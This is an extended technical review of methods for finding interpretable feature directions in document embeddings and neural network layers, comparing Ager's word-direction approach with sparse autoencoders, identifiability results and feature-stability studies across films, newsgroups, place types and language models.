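NDCG also gave the best depth-three trees on film genres, film keywords and 20 Newsgroups, though it wasn't best for every task. Ager, Kuželka and Schockaert (2018), in *Modelling Salient Features as Directions in Fine-Tuned Semantic Spaces*, expected accuracy and kappa to suit yes-or-no properties and NDCG to suit graded ones. They found no such clear pattern, so they tuned the choice of score for each task.

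Words that always occur together in the same posts can also score highly, whatever they mean, because those posts are easy to separate from the rest. In 20 Newsgroups, the words that scored highly in both the MDS and the Doc2Vec embedding include "skepticism", "chastity", "intellect", "shameful" and "surrender", along with an e-mail address stripped of its punctuation. These look more like the signature of one frequent poster, which survived the removal of footers, than words relevant to the task, as Ager describes the shared words.

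### Grouping similar words

A single word is often a poor name for a feature. In film reviews, "numbers" could refer to mathematics, and "serial" could refer to a series or a killer. The simplest remedy is to leave the direction unchanged and list the words with the most similar directions alongside the original word.

Ager also grouped the directions and replaced each group with a cluster direction, the average of its members. "Numbers" ended up in a group with "singing", "songs", "musical", "dance" and "broadway", which shows that reviewers meant musical numbers. Averaging may also improve measurement. Some reviewers call a film "bloody" and others call it "gory", so a direction based on both words may measure the amount of blood better than a direction based on either word alone.

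He compared two ways of forming the groups. One, k-means, scales every direction to length 1, so that the distance between two directions depends only on the angle between them. It then picks a set number of directions at random as centres, with those far from the existing centres more likely to be chosen. Each word joins its nearest centre, each centre moves to the average of its words, and these two steps repeat until the groups stop changing.

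Derrac and Schockaert's method takes the highest-scoring word as the first centre. It then repeatedly adds the word least similar to its closest existing centre, measured by cosine, until there are enough centres. Every other word is assigned to the centre most similar to it. Suppose "gore" has the highest score and points at 0 degrees, with "bloody" at 20, "love" at 80 and "romance" at 100. If we want two groups, "romance" becomes the second centre, "bloody" is grouped with "gore", and "love" with "romance". The cluster directions then point at 10 and 90 degrees.

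The aim is to choose high-scoring centres that are nearly at right angles, so that each covers a different property. The rule as Ager writes it doesn't quite do this, because it ranks opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, above perpendicular ones, with a cosine of 0. It could therefore use two centres for the two ends of a single scale.

The table gives the F1 scores of depth-three trees for the best settings Ager found. On 20 Newsgroups, both grouping methods did best with 200 clusters.

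| Task | Single words | K-means | Derrac and Schockaert's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.537 | 0.513 | 0.409 |
| Film genres | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.432 |
| Film keywords | 0.224 | 0.213 | 0.219 |
| Film age ratings | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.479 |
| Place types (Foursquare) | 0.531 | 0.511 | 0.425 |

On these tasks, the trees scored only slightly worse with K-means groups than with single words, and sometimes better, although they had far fewer features to choose from. The loss was larger on a collection of Reuters news stories, where F1 fell from 0.720 to 0.580. Ager thinks Derrac and Schockaert's method did worse because it depends too heavily on which words it first chooses as centres. If none of them relates to some property, the words for that property end up in other groups. But Ager and colleagues had found this method slightly better than K-means in their 2018 experiments, so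 the ranking seems to depend on the settings.

### When grouping blurs a feature

A group can also contain words that don't belong together. Ager gives the example of "cute", which reviewers use for romantic films and for films about animals. Suppose "romance" and "love" both point along (1, 0), and "cute" points 60 degrees away, along (0.5, 0.87). The average of the three is (0.83, 0.29), which is 19 degrees away from "romance". An animal film at (0, 2) scores 0 along the "romance" direction but 0.58 along the average. The averaged direction is therefore worse at finding romantic films, though slightly better at finding films about animals.

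The plot keyword "sequel" gave a similar result. K-means grouped "franchise", "sequels", "sequel" and "installments". Derrac and Schockaert's method added "entry" and "returns" to these, and its tree for the keyword did worse, even though the first split used the group. Ager thinks the extra words turned the direction too far, because reviewers also write about a character who returns.

For other keywords, the broader groups helped. Derrac and Schockaert's method put soldiers, battles, weapons and gunfights together, while K-means separated war from guns. The combined group worked better for recognising films with the keywords "machine-gun" and "shot-in-the-chest", which fit both subjects. The best group size therefore depends on the class, since a distinction that helps to identify one class can make another harder to identify.

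Ager aimed to find useful features and did not test whether people understand the labels. He suggests a test from topic-model research, in which people see a group's words plus one word from another group and have to spot the intruder.

### Features that apply to only some documents

Even a well-chosen group gets only one direction for the whole collection, although some properties apply to only part of it. For example, only films adapted from books can be compared by how closely they follow the book. Alshaikh (2021), in *Learning Facet-Specific Entity Embeddings*, attributes the problem to using a single measure of similarity. Two buildings can be similar in style and far apart in location, but a single space has only one distance between them.

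Conceptual spaces, in Gärdenfors's theory, have a separate space for each domain, such as colour or shape. Alshaikh and colleagues tried to get some of this structure from an ordinary embedding without cutting it into fixed parts. In their embedding of organisations, a hyperplane separated political organisations from the others fairly well. No single hyperplane worked well for organisations described as "democratic" or "left-wing", a distinction that matters mainly among political ones. They therefore found the directions in two rounds:

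1. Fit a direction for every word, keep the words with a kappa of at least 0.3, and group them with affinity propagation, a method that determines the number of groups itself.
2. For each group, train a new classifier to separate the entities whose descriptions contain at least one of its words from the rest. Its direction replaces the average and becomes a primary feature.
3. Take only the entities on the positive side of a primary feature, and repeat the search for words among them. The minimum kappa is now 0.1, because finer distinctions are harder to separate.
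4. Group the new words and fit their directions in the same way. These are the sub-features.

Every entity then gets a score on every sub-feature, even those it was not used to fit. A newspaper, for example, may be clearly left-wing even if it does not count as a political organisation.

Some sub-features resolve ambiguities that remained after grouping. Under the primary feature "delightful, cute", Alshaikh and colleagues found separate sub-features for romance, musicals and children's adventures. Under "gore, gory", they found one for zombie films and another for serial killers.

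With an MDS embedding of the films, adding sub-features to the primary features raised the F1 of depth-one trees on genres from 0.36 to 0.43. Arranging the ordinary word directions in a two-level hierarchy, without refitting them on part of the collection, gave 0.38, so most of the gain seems to come from the refitting. On the genres of music bands, sub-features raised the score only from 0.16 to 0.17, perhaps because the primary features already covered the genres that could be found.

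They also tried removing the overlap between a sub-feature d and its primary feature p:

d′ = d − ((d · p) / (p · p)) p

If "gory" is (1, 0) and "zombie" is (1, 1), the corrected direction for "zombie" is (0, 1), which has no gore component. The corrected version did slightly worse on film genres, at 0.41, but was the best overall on the noisy place-type data.

As a control, Alshaikh and colleagues also gave the trees up to 2,500 random directions. This control matters for all results from depth-limited trees. On film genres, random directions gave depth-one trees an F1 of 0.36, the same as the primary features. With enough directions to choose from, one will often match a genre by luck. On the countries of organisations, the primary features scored much higher than random directions, 0.67 against 0.40. Ager compared his features with raw coordinates, word weights and topic models, but a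 random control would have made his scores easier to interpret.

### Why outliers rank high

Selecting and grouping directions doesn't move the documents, so it can't correct a ranking that is wrong because a document is badly placed. Ager and colleagues illustrate this with a space of grey circles and squares that also contains one red triangle. The triangle resembles none of the other shapes, so an embedding based on similarity puts it far from them. If it lies far out along the directions for "light" and "square", it ranks as the lightest and squarest shape.

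The same thing happened in the film embedding. A Bollywood film with few reviews, written in language specific to Bollywood, ranked near the top on a variety of unrelated features. Among the place types, the outlier was "fence":

| Feature | Top three place types before correction | Top three after correction |
|---|---|---|
| spooky, creepy, scary | hallway, fence, building | hospital room, hospital ward, patient room |
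| dead, hole, death | fence, steps, park | grave, cemetery, graveyard |
| steep, climb, slope | mountain, landscape, national park | ski slope, steep slope, slope |

The last row shows a milder problem. Landscapes and national parks are not necessarily steep, but they resemble mountains, so they lie close to mountains and get similar scores.

### Moving documents to match their words

Ager and colleagues corrected the rankings using the word counts. For each cluster of words, they added up how often its words occur in each document and computed a PPMI weight for the cluster as a whole. A violent film whose reviewers never write "violent" can still get a high weight from "bloody", "brutal" and "gory", while a film that reviewers criticise only for its "violent language" gets a low one.

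These weights determine how the documents should rank. To change the scores only as much as the new order required, Ager and colleagues used isotonic regression, which finds target scores that never decrease along that order and have the smallest total squared difference from the existing dot products. Using the weights themselves as the new scores would be the simplest correction, but they differ so much from the dot products that the space would lose too much of its similarity structure.

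Suppose we list four films from lowest to highest cluster weight for "scary", and their current scores are 9, −3, 6 and 12. The first film is an outlier because it has the second-highest score even though its reviews suggest it is the least frightening. The scores 9 and −3 are in the wrong order, and the smallest change that fixes this is to replace both with their average, 3. The targets are now 3, 3, 6 and 12, which never decrease, so the procedure stops. If the third score had been 2 instead of 6, it would have been lower than the 3 before it, and the first three films would all have received the average of 9, −3 and 2, about 2.7.

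The outlier drops from 9 to 3, which ties it with the second film at the bottom. But the second film's score rises from −3 to 3 only because it is next to an outlier in the list. Many documents also have a cluster weight of exactly 0, and the published formula doesn't specify how to order them.

The targets are only numbers, and there may be no positions and directions that produce all of them at once. Ager and colleagues therefore trained a network with one hidden layer to come as close as possible:

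h = tanh(Wx + b)

g = Dh

loss = sum of (g − target)² over all documents and clusters

Here x is a document's old position and h is its new one. Each row of D is the new direction for one cluster, so g contains the document's new dot products. Training adjusts W, b and D together, so both the documents and the directions move. All the clusters share the same new space, so a meaningless cluster can make the other rankings worse. This is why the selection, grouping and correction steps were tuned together.

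Ager and colleagues used only word counts for training, but they chose settings such as the number of clusters by their F1 on labelled documents. The reported results therefore depend on some class labels, although the paper describes the method as fully unsupervised.

### What the correction gains and loses

The table shows F1 scores before and after correction. The embeddings come from MDS for every task except the last, which is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. That task uses PCA because its 50,000 reviews are too many for MDS. The last column gives scores for latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model that represents each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. The uncorrected scores differ from those in the grouping table because the experiments used different settings.

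| Task | Depth one | Depth three | Unrestricted | Topic model, depth one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Place types (Foursquare) | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Positive or negative review | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.79 |

Results for film genres improved most, and a single corrected direction did better than an unrestricted tree. Genres are prominent in reviews, so the clusters contain suitable words, such as "gore", "gory", "horror" and "gruesome". The topic model still performed much better on some of the place-type categories, which depend on properties that Flickr users rarely tag, such as geological features. In the task of separating positive from negative reviews, most clusters were about themes, so improving them helped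 little in predicting whether the reviewer liked the film.

Ager and colleagues argue that representing similarity inherently trades off against representing features as directions. The red triangle should be far from the other shapes for distance to show how different it is, but among the shapes that are neither light nor square for the directions to rank it correctly. The correction favours the rankings and can lose similarities that no cluster covers.

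Unrestricted trees give some idea of what the correction loses. They can combine many features, so they depend less on the quality of any one direction and have less to gain from the correction. The drop from 0.52 to 0.51 on film genres is too small to mean much by itself. On 20 Newsgroups with Doc2Vec, the score for unrestricted trees fell from 0.44 to 0.41, while the score for depth-one trees rose from 0.29 to 0.44. But on the Foursquare categories with averaged word vectors, the score for unrestricted trees rose from 0.31 to 0.41. A more direct test would check whether each document keeps the same nearest neighbours after the correction.

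If we applied the correction to a hidden layer, the new positions would partly reflect the word counts used as targets, so a good ranking would no longer show that the original layer contained that ranking.

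## Finding directions without labels

Ager's procedure finds a feature only if the collection contains a word for it, and Kim and colleagues' procedure needs someone to gather examples of it. If a network orders films by a property that nobody thought to name, both procedures will miss it. The alternative is to find directions from the activations alone and name each one afterwards by looking at the inputs that score highest on it.

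Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat most methods of this kind as one problem. Each method tries to write every activation x as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ form a dictionary, which is the same for all inputs. The weights z₁ to zₙ form a code, which differs from input to input. Many dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well, so each method adds constraints, and these amount to assumptions about how features combine:

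| Method | Assumption about how features combine | Number of directions in a layer with d dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each input has exactly one feature | Any |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Directions are perpendicular and their scores are uncorrelated | At most d |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Scores are statistically independent; directions can be at any angle | At most d |
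| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | Features only add up and never cancel out | Any |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only a few features are present in any one input | Any, usually more than d |

PCA's assumption that feature directions are perpendicular can easily fail. Suppose fright has the direction (1, 0) and romance has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the two scores are uncorrelated and vary equally. PCA then finds the perpendicular directions (2, 1) and (1, −2). The first ranks films by fright plus romance and the second by fright minus romance, so neither measures a single feature.

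ICA could recover both features in this example, because it allows any angle between their directions. But it requires the scores to be independent, meaning that knowing a film's fright score doesn't help predict its romance score. This is a stricter condition than a lack of correlation, and it is unlikely to hold for film genres.

NMF requires all activations, directions and codes to be zero or positive. It therefore works on ReLU layers, whose activations are never negative, but not on Ager's tanh layers. Fel and colleagues used variants that also work on layers with negative activations.

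### More features than dimensions

PCA and ICA can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can represent more features than that, which they call superposition. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then restore them through a ReLU.

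When the features were nearly always present, the network represented only the two most important of the five, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

The pentagon shows why it matters that features are rare. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are absent, the dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from each and applying a ReLU leaves only the correct feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are present together, each has a dot product of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has one of 0.62. Such errors are tolerable only if they seldom happen.

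A space with d dimensions has only d perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Features with almost perpendicular directions interfere very little, so larger layers can represent many more features. The limit on independent directions described earlier still applies, so the dot products overlap, and separating the features takes a nonlinear step such as the ReLU.

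Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. A network doesn't need superposition if it has enough dimensions. For example, Ager's word-input network has 100 nodes in its last hidden layer and only 23 film genres to predict, so it could give each genre its own direction.

### One activation through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for a dictionary that may be larger than the layer. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as follows:

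h = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d h + b_d

loss = (1/d) ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · L_sparse(h) + α · L_aux

x is an activation with d numbers, and h is its code, which usually has many more. The encoder computes h using the weights Wₑ, the constants bₑ and a nonlinear function σ, such as a ReLU. The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂, and each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second term favours codes that are mostly zero, and a common choice is the sum of the values in h, known as an L1 penalty. The third term trains units that have stopped activating to reconstruct the part of x that the other units leave out.

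Suppose a layer has two nodes, and a trained sparse autoencoder has the three units below. The autoencoder's constants are all 0, and a film's activation is (0.9, 0.4).

| Unit | Encoder weights | Result for (0.9, 0.4) | Value after ReLU | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | (1, −0.75) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1, 0) |
| Ghosts | (0, 1.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Weddings | (0, −1.25) | −0.5 | 0 | (−0.6, −0.8) |

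The code is (0.6, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 0.4), which matches the input exactly. Two dimensions hold three features here, as in superposition, because ghosts and weddings have opposite directions. However, if a film had equal amounts of both, they would cancel out and both would be lost.

A unit's value comes from the encoder's weights, not from the dot product with its decoder direction. For gore, that dot product would be 0.9, which is too high because the ghosts direction also points partly along the first axis. The encoder's weight of −0.75 corrects for this. The decoder direction describes how the activation changes when gore is added, while the encoder weights are used to detect gore. The difference of means and a classifier's weights differ in the same way.

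The L1 penalty also makes training favour values that are too small. With λ at 0.1, the code above has a penalty of 0.11 and no reconstruction error. If the encoder lowers both values by 0.1, the reconstruction becomes (0.74, 0.32) and the error rises to 0.016, but the penalty falls to 0.09. The total therefore drops from 0.11 to 0.106.

O'Neill and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a method called TopK, which keeps only the k largest values in the code and sets the rest to 0. A k that is too small encourages directions that mix features. With k at 1, the code for the film above would keep only the value for gore, and the reconstruction would be (0.6, 0). If gore and ghosts usually occur together, a single direction along (0.9, 0.4) would give a better reconstruction.

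Ager studied the hidden layers of his denoising autoencoders, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a tool for studying another network. It is trained on that network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed, and its hidden units are supposed to be the features. We could train one on the hidden layer of one of Ager's autoencoders, but any direction we found would then depend on both networks.

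### Features of scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues trained TopK sparse autoencoders on OpenAI embeddings of the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. The smallest of their three main autoencoders had 3,072 units, with 16 active for each abstract, and the largest had 9,216 units, with 64 active.

They used language models to name the units, in two steps:

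1. GPT-4o read the five abstracts that activated a unit most strongly, along with some that didn't activate it, and proposed a label.
2. GPT-4o mini received the label and six other abstracts, three of which activated the unit. For each abstract it gave its confidence that the unit would be active, from −1 to 1.

The unit's score is the correlation between these confidences and the correct answers. The median score was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning, with smaller autoencoders scoring higher. Some labels are ordinary topics, such as the cosmic microwave background, while others are harder to capture with a single word, such as "critique or refutation of theories", whose top abstract is about what would follow if string theory had no de Sitter vacua.

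A score based on six abstracts is rough, and this test is fairly easy. The inactive abstracts come from anywhere in the field, so a label that is too broad can still pick out the right three. The correct answers are also only yes or no, so a high score doesn't show that the unit ranks abstracts well, which was the purpose of Ager's directions. It also doesn't show that the unit is more useful than a simpler feature.

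O'Neill and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes by matching each direction in a larger one to the most similar direction in a smaller one. Some directions were almost identical to their match and received nearly the same label. Others covered only part of their match's topic, which is known as feature splitting. A few had little in common with any direction in the smaller autoencoder.

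They also looked for families of features within one autoencoder. They counted how often each pair of units was active on the same abstracts, adjusted for how common the units were, and linked the pairs that occurred together most. Each family has one frequently active parent feature linked to several rarer child features. In astrophysics, a parent typically occurred with its children 7 to 12 times as often as the children occurred with each other. In machine learning the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy was much weaker. Alshaikh and colleagues' primary features and sub-features have a similar structure, but their method needed words to find it.

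### Class directions in image classifiers

Fel and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on three image classifiers trained to recognise everyday objects and animals. They used each classifier's output weights as the known class directions in its last hidden layer. For each class, they took the largest dot product between its weights and any direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, then averaged over the classes. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every class direction.

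They compared an ordinary TopK autoencoder with their own archetypal version, which restricts where directions can point. Each direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights, so it can't point to a part of the space where there are no images. Averaging over every activation would take too much computing, so they averaged over 32,000 cluster centres instead and allowed each direction to deviate a little from the result. These are the scores with about 32,000 directions and the largest deviation they tried:

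| Classifier | TopK | Archetypal |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 0.29 | 0.50 |

On ConvNeXt, increasing the TopK autoencoder's dictionary to 512 directions left its score at 0.17. The archetypal version scored only 0.12 with 512 directions and the same deviation, so its advantage depends on the settings.

The dictionaries may contain the classes despite their low scores. Output weights are made for detection, and the best weights for detecting a signal can differ from the signal's direction. In Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example, the cosine between the two is only 0.71. Even a perfect dictionary could therefore score below 1. But this can't easily explain why two dictionaries for the same classifier score so differently.

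### When the directions are unique

Whether a method can recover the right directions is a question of identifiability. Locatello and colleagues showed in 2019 that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions (recounted in Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022, *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*).

Suppose fright f and romance r are independent, each normally distributed with variance 1. The mixtures (f + r)/√2 and (f − r)/√2 are then also independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Both pairs fit the films' positions equally well, so no method that uses only the positions can tell which pair is fright and romance.

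Leemann and colleagues asked which assumptions would be enough for a network that is already trained. They call a method's result correct if

M e = P S z

where e is an input's position in the hidden layer, z holds its true feature values, and each row of M is a direction that the method found. P may change the order of the features and S may change their scale, but the features may not mix.

PCA meets this standard if the true features are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. ICA meets it if the features are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed. Both guarantees fail for features that tend to occur together. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most of its pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. To explain this error, a method has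 to separate darkness from the lantern, although the two are correlated in the data.

One method for finding correlated features assumes that small changes in different features affect different pixels, as when one feature controls a bird's wings and another its legs. The method therefore looks for directions whose scores depend on separate sets of pixels. It can recover correlated features provided that the network ignores image changes that none of the features would cause. A weaker version allows the sets to overlap as long as the two patterns of change are perpendicular. In experiments, these methods matched the true features up to 29% better than competing methods.

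The assumption fits text less well, since gore and fright both affect how often reviewers write "blood". The theorems also require as many features as dimensions, so they don't cover superposition.

Sparsity can replace these assumptions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K of M features, where M may exceed the number of dimensions. If the features occur in every combination of K, in sufficiently varied amounts, and their directions are distinct enough to tell apart, no other dictionary of the same size can describe every activation exactly with K features. No dictionary can do this with fewer than K features, and a smaller dictionary sometimes needs at least 2K.

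They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. One word for "sidewalk-tree" would save space in this person's vocabulary. But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once each occurs alone.

Fel and colleagues tested recovery directly with collages of four objects from a known set of 9 to 20, using as many directions as there were objects in the set. They measured how accurately the best unit for each object predicted whether it was in the picture. On ResNet, TopK reached 82%, ICA 84% and the archetypal autoencoder 96%. The first two figures are less impressive given that always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine objects and 80% with twenty.

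### Different seeds, different features

Even if a unique best dictionary exists, training may not find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

The order of an autoencoder's units is arbitrary, so comparing two autoencoders requires matching their units first. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosines are at least 0.7.

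By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 units, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. For two autoencoders with 131,000 units trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different random seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

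Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One unit had the label "definite articles and other words commonly used in formal and legal language", with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its partner in the second autoencoder responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

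They attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change can improve. Ager's procedure avoids this problem when it fits directions, because logistic regression with a penalty on squared length has a single best solution. Refitting it to the same word and layer therefore gives the same direction, though retraining the network could still change that direction.

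Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues looked more closely at which features fail to reappear in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 units, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the networks, layers and dictionary sizes differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

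Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unequal numbers made the comparison fair because unstable features are active less often. The labels for unstable features also tended to describe spelling or punctuation rather than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these labels, compared with 11% of those for stable features.

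Although the unstable directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in one plane can replace one another in a sum, so each run may settle on a different set. This is a plausible cause of instability in real networks, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it is the only one. In GPT-2, the unstable directions spread over roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, so the region they share is not narrow.

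An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the same features as one trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). On the language model Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens gave a reconstruction only modestly worse than the reference, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

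They also proved that the features of two such autoencoders will converge if both minimise the same loss with enough data, training reaches the optimum, and the optimum is unique. More data helps meet only some of these conditions. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features stopped falling at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

### Making the features reproducible

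One remedy is to go back to the ReLU with an L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two with about the same number of active units. With the ReLU and L1 penalty, 81% of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but the autoencoder explained only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal autoencoder to avoid this trade-off. They tested it on DINOv2, an image model trained without class labels. The average cosine between matched directions from different runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK, and the reconstructions were equally good. But part of this stability may come from a shared starting point. In their published pseudocode, each direction starts at the cluster centre with the same number, so runs that use the same centres would begin with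 the same directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features, but the method requires training several autoencoders to produce one.

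Peng and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries will help, because they should keep the most common features of the smaller ones and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 units had a match in every larger dictionary. Paulo and Belrose had found that larger autoencoders share a smaller proportion of their features, but both results can be true, because the roughly 2,900 persistent directions are only 2% of the largest dictionary. They are therefore little evidence about the rare features that make up most of it. A match required a cosine of only 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

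Their theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting will return when the dictionary is large enough. As predicted, a feature for the initial letter "a" became harder to find as narrower features for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over, then easier again in the largest dictionaries. This difficulty disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many active units as the largest, so splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active units.

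Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The median for PCA was 1%, even though PCA returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data. Repeating a method on the same data is therefore a weak test of whether its directions come from the network or from the particular texts.

As another control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features reappeared across seeds, but their automatic labels could still get high scores. A high-scoring label is therefore not enough to show that a direction reflects something the network learned.

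## Comparing hidden-layer features with unsupervised embeddings

Ager tested whether a network trained to recognise genres gives better directions for describing films than an embedding made without labels. He again used depth-limited trees to compare directions from the hidden layers of his two classifiers with those from unsupervised embeddings.

### What a tree with one split measures

A depth-one tree that splits on a direction d puts document e in the class if e · d is greater than a threshold T. The tree is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to d. T can take any value, but d must be one of the word directions, while a linear support vector machine can use any direction in the space. If the two do equally well, a single word's direction captures the class about as well as a direction fitted to the class itself.

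For film genres in an MDS embedding, a depth-one tree had an F1 of 0.30 when it chose among the coordinates and 0.45 when it chose among single-word directions. The support vector machine scored 0.53, so the word directions closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the coordinates and its score. Some of this gain probably comes from having many directions to choose from. Alshaikh and colleagues' random directions also did better than raw coordinates usually do.

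An F1 score alone doesn't show whether a tree misses posts that belong to a group or includes posts that don't. With single-word directions from a 50-dimensional Doc2Vec embedding of 20 Newsgroups, depth-one trees found 84% of the posts in a group, but only 25% of the posts they selected belonged there. A single direction could place most of a group on one side without separating it from similar posts. Depth-three trees found 45% of the posts in a group, and 67% of the posts they selected belonged there.

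Ager's comparison of hidden layers uses depth-three trees, which can have up to seven splits. A good score means that a few directions together predict a class, but it doesn't show that any single direction captures that class.

### How Ager trained the networks

Ager trained each network on one task per collection: film genres, Foursquare categories of places, or newsgroups. Each output node gives the probability p that a document belongs to one class. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each class is

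loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

Here t is 1 if the document belongs to the class and 0 if it doesn't. The network gave the slasher film in the three-film example a 0.96 probability of horror, so the loss is 0.04. If it had given a probability of 0.04, the loss would have been 3.2. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on the weights.

Apart from the tanh function, Ager followed published recommendations for simple text classifiers. He used Adagrad, a training algorithm that takes smaller steps for weights that have already had many large corrections, so the weights of rare words can still change late in training. He also used dropout, which sets a share of the activations, picked at random, to 0 at each training step so that the network can't depend too much on any one node. He used the tuning documents to choose this share, between 10% and 75%, and the number of passes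 through the data, between 100 and 300.

With a 100-dimensional embedding, the embedding-input network has 10,000 weights between its input and its hidden layer. The word-input network can take up to 100,000 words as input, so its first layer alone can have 100 million weights. Ager fitted these weights to about 7,500 films or about 200 place types. The number of place types is so small because the Foursquare task includes only 391 of the 1,383.

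### Tree scores for the three spaces

The table gives the F1 scores. The trees all have a depth of three.

| Classifier | Films | Places | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on the unsupervised embedding | 0.532 | 0.630 | 0.628 |
| Embedding-input network | 0.559 | 0.563 | 0.628 |
| Word-input network | 0.435 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Tree on word directions from the unsupervised embedding | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.537 |
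| Tree on word directions from the embedding-input network | 0.505 | 0.461 | 0.510 |
| Tree on word directions from the word-input network | 0.502 | 0.522 | 0.665 |
| Tree on cluster directions from the unsupervised embedding | 0.506 | 0.544 | 0.513 |
| Tree on cluster directions from the embedding-input network | 0.472 | 0.542 | 0.478 |
| Tree on cluster directions from the word-input network | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.683 |

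The word-input network's features did better than those from the unsupervised embeddings in five of the six comparisons and were only 0.005 behind in the other. The embedding-input network's features did better only once, with single words on films, and were up to 0.048 behind in the other comparisons. Ager's conclusion that the network features perform "as well as or better than" the unsupervised ones is therefore fair for the word-input network but wrong for the embedding-input network.

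On 20 Newsgroups, the embedding-input network may have lowered the score by less than the table suggests. Ager describes the network's input as a 100-dimensional Doc2Vec embedding, but the baseline of 0.537 matches his score for a 50-dimensional one. The 100-dimensional embedding scored 0.517 with single words, almost the same as the network's 0.510.

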